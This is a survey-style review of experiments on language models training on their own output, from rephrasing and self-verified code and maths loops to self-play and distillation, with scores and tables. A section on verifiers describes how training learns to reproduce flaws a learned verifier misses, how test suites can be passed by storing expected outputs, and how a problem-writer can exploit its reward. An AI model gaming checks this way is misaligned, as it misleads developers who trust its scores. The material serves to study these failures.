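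A 70B model is a much bigger step up from an 8B model than one round of rephrasing is likely to produce, so 1.2% is probably a generous estimate of what a second round would gain from a better writer. The first round gained 16.6%, which makes r about 0.07, and a loop with that ratio could never gain more than about 17.9% in total. The estimate is rough because the 16.6% comes from runs of up to 840 million tokens and the 1.2% from runs of up to 420 million, but r would have to be more than ten times larger to reach 1.

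Kotha and colleagues also trained the rephrasing model on the documents before it rephrased them, which is close to what a second round would involve. The trained model's text was no more useful than the original model's.

The likely reason is that an 8B model can already restate a paragraph accurately, so a larger one has little to add. The result may not hold for harder kinds of writing, such as constructing new problems or explaining a difficult proof. A stronger writer helps more in distillation, where it supplies the answers as well as the wording. In the bootstrapped pretraining experiment, the writer's error rate fell from 15.1% to 8.7%, but the better writer had been trained on five times as much real text, not on an earlier round of its own output.

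### Unfiltered answers to programming problems

The largest gain from training on unchecked output came in code generation. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model answer about 10,000 competitive programming problems once each, then trained it on the answers. They removed empty replies and one-line stubs but never ran the code. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems from early 2025, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models they tested improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

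The proposed explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value that has to follow "if n ==". At a "fork", several are reasonable, such as the opening of a loop or of a recursive function. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A low temperature favors the most likely token, which helps at locks, while a high one spreads probability across more tokens, which helps at forks, so no single temperature suits both.

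Zhang and colleagues sampled the training answers at a shifted temperature and usually allowed only the most likely tokens. Training on those samples makes the many unlikely, wrong tokens even less likely, which matters most at the locks, and still leaves several good options at the forks. These small changes add up. If a program has 200 locks and the model picks a wrong token at each one 0.2% of the time, it gets all of them right 67% of the time. Cutting that error rate to 0.1% raises the figure to 82%, even though the model hasn't learned any new algorithms.

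Two checks support this account. Adjusting the original model's temperature without any training left its score between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the training did something that a change of settings could not. In the second check, the model was trained on deliberately bad answers, sampled at a temperature of 2 with no limit on unlikely tokens. About 62% of them contained no usable code, and many drifted into multilingual gibberish. Its score still rose from 42.4% to 48.1%, so correct answers can't be the main source of the gain. The size of the gain does depend on tuning, though. In a separate search over settings on the same benchmark, the best result was 49.7%.

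Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found the opposite with a similar recipe. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers to about 9,000 programming questions, and it did worse than before on both versions of LiveCodeBench they tested. It improved only when the model first screened the answers itself. A plausible reason is that Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, whereas Zhang and colleagues got their best results from much more random sampling. If the benefit comes from reshaping the model's probabilities, ordinary sampling would bring in its mistakes without much of the reshaping. Neither group tested this.

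*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) ran the loop for five rounds on four code models. In each round, each model answered a fixed pool of prompts, and the researchers trained it on 5,000 of its answers. The figures are the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with strict tests.

| Model | Start | After five unfiltered rounds |
|---|---|---|
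| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% | 4.3% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% | 13.4% |

These are real collapses. By the fifth round, only about a third of the Qwen model's training answers would run. Training only on code that compiled left the model at 9.8%, and training only on answers it rated highly left it at 12.2%, both far below where it started. The self-rating had stopped working as a filter, since 32.0% of the answers it accepted would run, compared with 33.4% with no filter. Song and colleagues prove that this has to happen in the limit. If a model gives the same rating to everything it is likely to write, filtering by that rating has no effect.

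### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the writer started from | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Nothing, or a few tokens of real text | 3 | Slightly worse |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Nothing | 1 | Better for Qwen, mostly not for LLaMA |
| Kotha and colleagues | Whole documents | 1 | Much better on QuALITY, slightly on anatomy |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Whole documents | 1 | Better |
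| Kim and colleagues | Whole documents, with an outside writer | 1 | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Programming problems | 1 | Better |
| Lee and Liang | Programming problems | 1 | Worse on code without a filter |
| Song and colleagues | A fixed pool of programming prompts | 5 | Much worse |

Nakamura and colleagues think that experiments show self-improvement because people design them well, choosing the prompts and filtering the output. Their own experiment doesn't test this, since it has no carefully designed pipeline, but the table gives some support, as all three studies that began from whole documents found gains. A person who picks documents about a subject, or 10,000 good programming problems, chooses which parts of its knowledge the model practises.

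However, human prompts are neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. The small Qwen model improved without any, although people chose the temperature and the learning rate. Song's models got much worse on a fixed set of programming prompts.

The results also depend on what each study measured. Nakamura and colleagues measured general knowledge and how well a model still predicted its original corpus. Zhang and colleagues measured programming, and found that the trained 30B models held roughly steady on mathematics and other coding tests. A model can improve on a test of skill while forgetting details, as Pythia's memorised passages show. That would be progress for someone who wants a better programming assistant, but the lost details would worry a developer planning to pretrain the next model on the output. QuALITY's questions matched the training documents, so its 16.6% is weak evidence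 of how much rephrasing would help with general knowledge.

Only two of the eight studies ran more than one round, and in both the models got worse under every setting. The other six stopped after one round, without having the improved model write the next set of training data. So no study has directly measured r for unchecked self-training in which the first round helped.

Zhang's and Song's results differ in models and sampling as well as in the number of rounds. But the proposed mechanisms suggest that a second round would add less than the first, because training can remove the tail of wrong tokens only once and a model has a limited set of existing abilities to bring out. Repeating Zhang's recipe on the trained model's own output would test this directly and take about as much compute as the first round.

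## Experiments that train models on their own checked answers

Song and colleagues' filters checked whether code compiled and whether the model rated it highly, but not whether it gave the right output. Many other experiments do check the answers, and most improve the model for at least a round or two. The training loop in these experiments has five steps.

1. The model writes answers to a set of problems, usually several for each. In some versions it writes the problems too.
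2. A verifier marks each answer as right or wrong.
3. The researchers keep the answers that pass.
4. They train the model on those answers.
5. The new model starts again at step 1.

The accuracy of the training data depends heavily on how many wrong answers the verifier passes. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 190 right ones and 40 wrong ones, so about 83% of the training data is right. If it passed only 1% of wrong answers, 8 would get through and about 96% of the data would be right.

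The filter multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. This ratio is 19 for the weaker verifier and 95 for the stricter one.

| Right answers before the filter | After it, if 5% of wrong answers pass | After it, if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

The same verifier can work well on problems the model often solves and be nearly useless on problems it almost never solves, because wrong answers can outnumber right ones among those it accepts. These hard problems are the ones the model could learn most from. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so it can find one correct proof among a thousand attempts. This is largely why training models on their own checked answers works best in mathematics and code.

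### AlphaZero, STaR and reinforcement learning

AlphaZero ran this loop on board games, using the rules of each game as an error-free verifier.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the loop to language models in *STaR*. They showed a model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, had it reason through many questions, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked it to write reasoning that led to it. After training on the reasoning they kept, the model did about as well on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. The method checked only the final answer against the answer key, so it also kept faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

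Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the same loop with much shorter rounds. In the simplest form of RL, each attempt moves the parameters in the direction that makes that attempt more likely, multiplied by its reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, wrong attempts have no effect, and the update is ordinary training on the right answers. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for a reward of −1 for wrong answers, but only by assuming that right and wrong attempts pull the parameters in exactly opposite directions wherever they differ. In practice, RL also makes failed attempts less likely and updates the model after each small batch. Experiments with separate rounds are therefore only a rough guide to RL, but they make it much easier to see whether the gains are shrinking.

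### Checking against an answer key

Costello's team had two of Google's Gemma 2 models write ten solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They kept solutions whose final answer matched the key and trained on 2,000 of them, with at most one per problem. In each later round, the newest model wrote new solutions to replace the old ones, so the dataset never grew. The scores are for a single attempt at 500 test problems.

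| Round | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.9% | 66.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 81.1% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 82.3% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 57.6% | not run |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The 2B model levelled off below 58%, too low for the 100% maximum to explain the plateau. On the same test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters went from 78.6% to 91.5% in one round.

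A better explanation is that, after the first round, the 2B model mostly got better at finding on its first attempt answers that it could already find within 20. When it had 20 attempts at each problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in the first round and then stayed almost the same. By contrast, training on 6,000 solutions written by people raised that share to 85.6%, but raised the first-attempt score only to 44.0%.

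The filter helped. Training on 2,000 unfiltered answers raised the first-attempt score to 45.1%, compared with 52.5% for filtered answers, and reduced the share of problems solved within 20 attempts to 71.6%. Some of the first round's gain may be better formatting, because the test marked answers wrong if their format didn't match.

On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 9B model was trained on its own correct programs, and its score rose from 5.1% to 7.3%, then to 7.6% and 7.9%. With only 140 test problems, the later gains are too small to mean much. Costello and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't show whether either skill carries over to the other.

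### Models that check their own answers

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model could learn from its own judgements without an answer key, which would be outside information. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Gemma 3 4B wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each one several times. A solution counted as right or wrong only if a large enough majority of the judgements agreed, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted to the ones it had rejected.

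Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%. The last figure is generous because it comes from the best of four majority thresholds the researchers tried in the third round, and the other three scored below the second round. A final round using the true answers raised accuracy to about 53%. The model could still learn a good deal from these puzzles, so it seems to have been limited by its own judgement of which answers were correct.

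Larger models judge their own answers better. A 1B model gained almost nothing, while a 12B model that also revised its solutions in response to its own criticism reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with the true answers. If that trend continues, strong models may hardly need to be given the correct answers for problems like these.

Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on 20,000 questions from a general reasoning collection, including proofs and scientific questions that a program can't check. This raised its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 75.8% to 77.4%, but didn't improve its GSM8K score. Its Knights and Knaves score rose by about 2 points, compared with 10 points after one round of training on the puzzles themselves.

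*Self-Improvement in Language Models* offers an explanation called "sharpening". It starts from the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at producing good ones. Self-training can therefore use a model's ability to judge answers to improve the ones it produces, although this training adds no information that the model lacked. This fits the puzzle results, since training improved the first attempt but hardly changed how many puzzles the model solved in 32 attempts.

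A majority vote is a simpler check. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, had Llama 3 8B Instruct write 75,000 mathematical word problems and reword any that were too alike. The model then answered each problem five times, and the most common answer became the label. After one round of training, its score on GSM8K rose from 34.5% to 63.3%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the untrained model already scored 75.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, and the trained model scored 77.6% with the same examples. Training mostly taught the model to do without the examples, although the researchers could not get the untrained model above 45.1% by rewording the prompt. Without the vote, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the five-example test. Increasing the number of problems from 75,000 to 150,000 did not improve the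 results, and scores on five tests outside mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.6 points.

Lee and Liang built a stricter self-check. They had Qwen3-4B write eight answers to each question and put each one through three tests. The model guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question, looked for factual errors, and judged whether the answer was completely correct. It ran each test five times, and a single failure ruled the answer out. One round of training on the answers that passed raised its scores by an average of 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in coding. In mathematics, training on unfiltered answers added just over 2 points, and filtering them with a single plain question about correctness added 4.9, so most of the gain came from careful checking.

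Lee and Liang also applied the same checks to the untrained model at test time, using up to 168 calls per problem. With these checks, the untrained model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition, while the trained model scored 69.3% with one call. Training had therefore stored the benefit of the checking in the model's parameters. A second round would help only if the model had also become a better judge. Qi's team found that the 4B model judged puzzles more accurately after one round, but its gains still shrank. Lee and Liang stopped after one round. They trained on mathematics, science and code separately, so the science gain did not come from training on mathematics.

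### Problems that keep getting harder

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues made the problems harder each round, whereas the experiments above kept them the same or nearly the same. The researchers first trained small Transformers (14 million parameters) on correct multiplications of numbers with up to five digits. In each round, the models then answered slightly longer problems and trained on their own answers.

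For the check, they trained five copies from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-digit by six-digit problems, a single copy was right 31% of the time, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. The vote raised the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 31. It works because each problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so copies that make mistakes rarely make the same mistake.

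Without a filter, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds. With the vote and a rule that removed suspiciously short answers, the models reached ten-digit by ten-digit problems in 41 rounds, or in 19 with a faster schedule.

On two easier tasks, adding numbers written backwards and copying strings, the models needed no filter, and each round increased how far beyond its training lengths a model could go and still be accurate. If a model trained on numbers of up to *L* digits can handle 1.1*L* digits, each round can multiply *L* by 1.1, and r is 1.1. This is the clearest case of a self-training loop with r above 1, but the task is unusually well suited to it, because adding 100-digit numbers takes the same procedure as adding 10-digit numbers, repeated more often. Lee's team also supplied the problems, and they used the true answers to decide how much to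 increase the length in each round of the faster schedule. Multiplication worked only when the training examples spelled out the intermediate steps.

The order of problems can matter in less artificial settings too. In the Knights and Knaves experiment, training on easy puzzles and then harder ones gave 44.8%, compared with about 41% for mixing them. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* proves that easy-to-hard training has better guarantees than a fixed mixture, under certain conditions on the starting model, task difficulty and the number of samples.

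Models make more mistakes as problems get harder, and Lee and colleagues call this build-up an "error avalanche". A model that trains on some wrong 19-digit answers does worse on 20-digit problems, so its next set of answers contains more mistakes, and eventually accuracy crashes. The models also memorised the wrong answers they had trained on. When the researchers added mistakes on purpose, models that had been through 20 rounds tolerated more of them than models that had been through five.

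Other experiments also found that the labels models make for themselves get worse over time. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) builds the answer to a large problem from the model's answers to smaller ones. Its share of correct labels fell from 99.1% to 93.8% over 12 rounds of finding routes through a grid, and from 90.6% to 80.6% over three rounds of writing Bash commands.

Falling label accuracy doesn't always stop a model from improving. In *VisPlay* (2025), a model that writes its own questions about images improved from 44.0% to 49.0% on a fixed set of them, while the estimated accuracy of its labels fell from 72% to 61%. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), label accuracy rose over three rounds, even though the selected problems got harder. Label accuracy seems to depend on whether the model improves faster than its problems get harder.

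### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, the model supplies the problems as well as the answers. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) traces recent self-play work from SPIN, in which a model trains against its own previous version. SPIN provably converges on the distribution of the data it started from, so that data limits how much the model can improve. Later methods use no human tasks.

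In Absolute Zero, a model writes small reasoning tasks about code and then solves them, while a program that runs the code checks both the tasks and the answers. Qi and colleagues tested the released 7B model on other subjects. It scored 74.4% on MATH500, about the same as the developer's ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, but it scored lower on the hardest mathematics problems (32.8% against 49.7%) and on Knights and Knaves (5.1% against 18.1%). The comparison is imperfect because Absolute Zero started from the raw pretrained model, while the other version had received more conventional training. Still, the results are no evidence that practice on self-made code tasks carries over widely to other subjects.

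R-Zero splits one model into a challenger and a solver. The challenger learns to pose problems that the solver can only just manage, and the solver trains on them. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's average score on mathematics tests with a 4B Qwen model peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The score of R-Diverse, a variant that does more to keep the problems varied, rose in all five rounds, to 52.6. The gains were smaller on a wider set of tests, probably because all the training problems were mathematical.

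The most informative self-play results come from *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026). A 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own tasks, an interpreter supplied the correct outputs, and the model trained on them for three rounds. The researchers repeated the process three times and tested each model on 889 items, none of which the original model had answered.

| Round | Items answered (average of three runs) | Newly answered, all runs | Lost, all runs |
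|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 103 | 0 |
| 2 | 57 | 95 | 26 |
| 3 | 70 | 103 | 66 |

The gains shrank from 34 items to 23 and then 12, so r was about 0.67 and then 0.54. The models still learned to answer about 100 new items per round, but progress slowed because they got more and more of the old ones wrong. Some of these changes are probably luck on borderline items. If the rest are forgetting, keeping more of the earlier training data might help, and that would be much easier to fix than a lack of new things to learn.

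| Loop | Verifier | Rounds | r | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2B model | Answer key | 4 | 0.33, 0.26, 0.78 | Not tested |
| Costello and colleagues, 9B model | Answer key | 3 | 0.08, 0.08 | Not tested |
| Qi and colleagues, 4B model | The model itself | 3 | 0.27, 0.31 | Little change |
| Sun and colleagues | Vote among the model's five answers | 1 | Not measurable | Almost no change |
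| Lee and Liang | The model itself | 1 | Not measurable | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues, multiplication | Vote among five models, plus a length rule | 41, or 19 on the faster schedule | Not reported | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues, copying and backwards addition | None | Up to about 100 | Above 1 | Not tested |
| *The Frontier Must Grow* | Interpreter | 3 | 0.67, 0.54 | Most of an earlier gain did not transfer |

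The 0.78 is weak evidence because it comes from two gains of less than a point each. Apart from that value and those for copying and backwards addition, every r in the table is well below 1, even when the verifier is perfect. Better checking raises the level at which these loops stop improving, but it doesn't by itself make each round's gain larger than the last.

### How training exploits a verifier's mistakes

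A learned verifier, such as a second model that scores answers, is right most of the time, but its mistakes tend to share a feature, such as a confident tone or a kind of faulty step that it always overlooks. The model being trained can learn to reproduce that feature.

The stricter verifier from the start of this section passes 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, then out of 100,000 attempts, 95 right answers and 999 wrong ones pass. If the wrong answers that pass all share a flaw that the verifier never notices, and after training the model writes only the kinds of answer it trained on, about 9% of its answers are now right and 91% have the flaw. The verifier's pass rate rises from about 1% to more than 99%, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model had mastered the problem. Further rounds can't help, because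 the verifier no longer separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Real cases are rarely this extreme, since a model trains on many problems at once, but the mechanism is the same. Programs that check answers can also accept wrong ones. If a test suite tries only five inputs, a program can pass by storing the five expected outputs.

The part of the model that writes problems can also exploit its reward. For example, if its reward is highest when the solver's answers disagree, it gets as much reward for a badly worded problem as for a hard one. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this kind of exploitation. It also cites a study that found the rule for which problems enter training mattered more for stability than the design of the reward.

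Researchers can be misled in the same way. In an earlier part of the project behind *The Frontier Must Grow*, the models improved over three rounds on the loop's own test questions. When the researchers tested the same skills with neutrally worded questions, most of the gain disappeared, because the models had adapted to the loop's wording.

Majority voting needs no learned judge, but *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that it works only where answers can match exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. For tasks like essay writing, where good answers differ, developers usually use a model as judge, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the judge's competence then limits the loop.

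### The dispute over leaving mathematics and code

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out a disagreement about how far this limit reaches. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, thinks AI will get past it quickly. He and other optimists describe a scenario in which AI first automates its own software research, where code is easy to check and the experts already work at the company. That research then finds an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. A system using it could learn mostly in digital environments and would need only a little human data to pick up a new field.

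Davidson's main evidence is that people learn to drive or practise law from a tiny fraction of the data current models use, so an efficient learning algorithm must be possible. He also argues that law and medicine need different skills, but that someone moving between them doesn't start from scratch.

These experiments can't settle whether he is right. They train a model's parameters with a fixed learning algorithm, so weak gains in other subjects don't show what a better algorithm could do. But his argument also gives little support to the claim that today's methods are enough, because it relies on an algorithm that nobody has found yet.

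Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, doubts that the first stage would go so smoothly. AI research includes designing experiments, judging which ideas are worth trying, and running very large computing clusters. Much of the knowledge this requires is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks it would take months to collect enough data, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. He also thinks an automated researcher would be worse at finding new paradigms, which directly challenges Davidson's scenario.

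Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work to become competent in each field. Davidson answers this sort of worry by saying the market will find a way, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

Money may not be the main constraint, though. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds RL environments for several frontier AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of experts holds the work back. To train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. He says firms that try to go too fast will "just produce slop". He sells these environments, so he has some interest in people thinking they are hard to make, but his account fits the results above,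 where the quality of the checking made a large difference.

His account also bears on whether the loop is closed. An RL environment contains a verifier, so if only scarce experts can build good environments, each new skill depends on outside help and some of the gain comes from the experts. McIntyre thinks this could eventually change. Models that could build reliable environments for work they can't yet do would remove the bottleneck, but the puzzle experiment suggests this is difficult, because the 4B model's own judgement failed before it had learned all it could.

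Reed and Patel are probably right about current methods in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. But some answers outside mathematics and code can also be checked. Lee and Liang's model improved on science questions with definite answers, and parts of most professions have such answers too. For example, a program can check whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, but not whether the brief will persuade a judge. Reed expects these frictions to lengthen the process by several years but not stop it, so he and Davidson disagree mostly about speed.

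## Experiments on distillation from teacher to student

Developers can use distillation to train a weaker model on a stronger one's output, even for work that no program can check. Whether this counts towards recursive self-improvement depends on whether a student can end up better than its teacher, and on where the extra skill comes from when it does.

### Softened probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described the method in its standard form. They worked with classifiers, which are networks that sort things into classes. A classifier gives each class a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

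*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the teacher sees a picture of a BMW and gives these scores. (The objects are Hinton and colleagues' example, but the scores are made up.)

| Class | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

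An ordinary label for a picture of a BMW contains only the word "BMW", while the teacher's probabilities also show that the picture looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. At *T* = 1, the carrot's probability is too small to have much effect on training. At *T* = 2 it is more than five times larger, so the student gets a useful signal about the unlikely classes too.

The student trains at the same raised temperature and is then used at *T* = 1. If it matches the teacher perfectly at *T* = 2, its scores are also 2 apart, so at *T* = 1 it gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 again. Softening therefore doesn't make the student's final predictions less confident.

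Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at *T* = 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once the researchers had corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

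The same method can compress a group of models into one. Averaging the predictions of ten speech-recognition networks raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

### Text, probabilities and on-policy distillation

In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. Lambert points out in *Lecture 7* that people now mostly use "distillation" to mean training a weaker model on text that a stronger one writes, which is simpler than Hinton's method.

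| Method | Source of the text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | An existing collection, or the teacher | A probability for every possible next token |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | The text alone |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Its probabilities for the tokens in the student's text |

A developer can train a student on text from any teacher whose output they can read, including a rival company's model. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities token by token works only if both models split text into the same tokens.

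A student trained on the teacher's text only sees situations the teacher gets into. After a mistake of its own, it is in a position its training never covered, so it is more likely to make another. Lambert borrows a result from research on imitation. If the student goes wrong with probability ε at each step while it is on the teacher's path, its expected errors over *L* steps can grow in proportion to ε*L*². With ε = 1 in 10,000 and a 1,000-token answer, a student that never recovers from its first mistake makes about 50 errors on average, compared with 0.1 for one that recovers at once. Lambert treats this as an analogy, because a language model's tokens aren't simply right or wrong.

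On-policy distillation deals with this by having the teacher correct the student's own attempts.

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher calculates the probability it would have given to each token in that answer.
3. The signal for each token is ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.

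If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the signal is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.6 when the teacher gives it 0.9. This method gives a separate correction for every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer.

On-policy distillation can take far less compute than RL. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating the result at a fraction of the cost of RL. The GPU hours presumably exclude training the teacher, so the comparison is fair only if a developer already has one.

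### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning model, contains the clearest early comparison of distillation with RL. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba. It trained one on text generated by R1, without RL, and the other with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science.

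| Test | R1 (the teacher) | Distilled 32B | 32B with RL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

The distilled model won on every test, by 13 points on average, but always scored below its teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

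Later comparisons disagree about the size of the gap between distillation and RL. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used the same Qwen model and found that training on only 920 of R1's solutions beat three RL-only models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a test by the French company Mistral in which distillation beat RL by 60.7 to 58.9. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on Qwen2.5-32B, a model trained with a strong RL recipe averaged 93.6% across three mathematics tests, ahead of DeepSeek's distilled model at 91.4%. Both models score at least 90% on each test, so the average is weak evidence about harder problems. Still, the size of distillation's advantage clearly depends on how good the RL is, and DeepSeek's 25-point lead on AIME is probably at the high end.

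A teacher's score alone doesn't determine how much a student learns from it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) student with two teachers. One was the same 1.5B model after further RL, and the student made up more than 80% of the difference between them. The other was a 7B model from the student's own family. It scored slightly higher than the 1.5B teacher, but the student didn't improve at all. Li and colleagues think the 7B model had learned from the same data and recipe as the student, so it had little new to teach.

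*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has a similar result for a larger student. An 8B model learned from the difference between an "expert" model and a weaker reference model. With a 14B expert and a 4B reference, the student averaged 18% on eight mathematics competitions. When the expert was the same 4B model after RL, the student averaged 45% to 47%, so the 4B model was a much better teacher than one more than three times its size. RL seems to have created the skill in these cases, and distillation copied it.

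### Students that exceed their teachers

*Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) starts from the fact that a student outperforms its teacher overall if its total advantage on the inputs where it does better exceeds its total shortfall on the rest. For example, a student that is 5 points better on 40% of questions and 2 points worse on the other 60% comes out 0.8 points ahead.

Averaging is one source of such an advantage. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pretrained a 1.7B model on 50 billion tokens and used it to teach a second model of the same size on the same amount of text. The student learned from both real text and the teacher's probabilities. It outperformed an identical model trained without a teacher by 1.0% on text like its training data, 3.5% on other kinds of text, and 1.5% on 15 standard tests. These are relative gains, so the last is less than one percentage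 point. Like Kim and colleagues' self-distilled models, the student probably gets some of the benefit of averaging two models, which is available only once.

Lu and Liu also found that a stronger teacher wasn't always better. The largest gain on the standard tests, 4.3%, came from a 1.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens. An 8B teacher trained on the same amount added only 2.8%. A 4.3% gain brings the best of these students to about 41.8%, still below its teacher's 43.2%.

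A student can also exceed its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a model at about the level of GPT-2 label examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on the labels. They measured how much of the gap the student recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (GPT-4 trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 and GPT-4 would score 90 when trained on correct labels, a GPT-4 student that scores 75 after training on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions, which made it easier for the student to disagree with its teacher. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak teacher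 brings out abilities the strong model learned in pretraining rather than teaching it new ones.

In theory, how far a student can improve on its teacher depends on the set-up. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories give the student, such as greater capacity or stopping training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. In other cases, the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

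The most impressive weak-to-strong result uses chess puzzles. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was right from the teacher's internal activity, and kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be right. They started with a 0.6B teacher that solved 6.9% of the puzzles, then used each student as the teacher for a larger one.

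| Training of the student | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered answers, straight from the 0.6B model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered answers, along the chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
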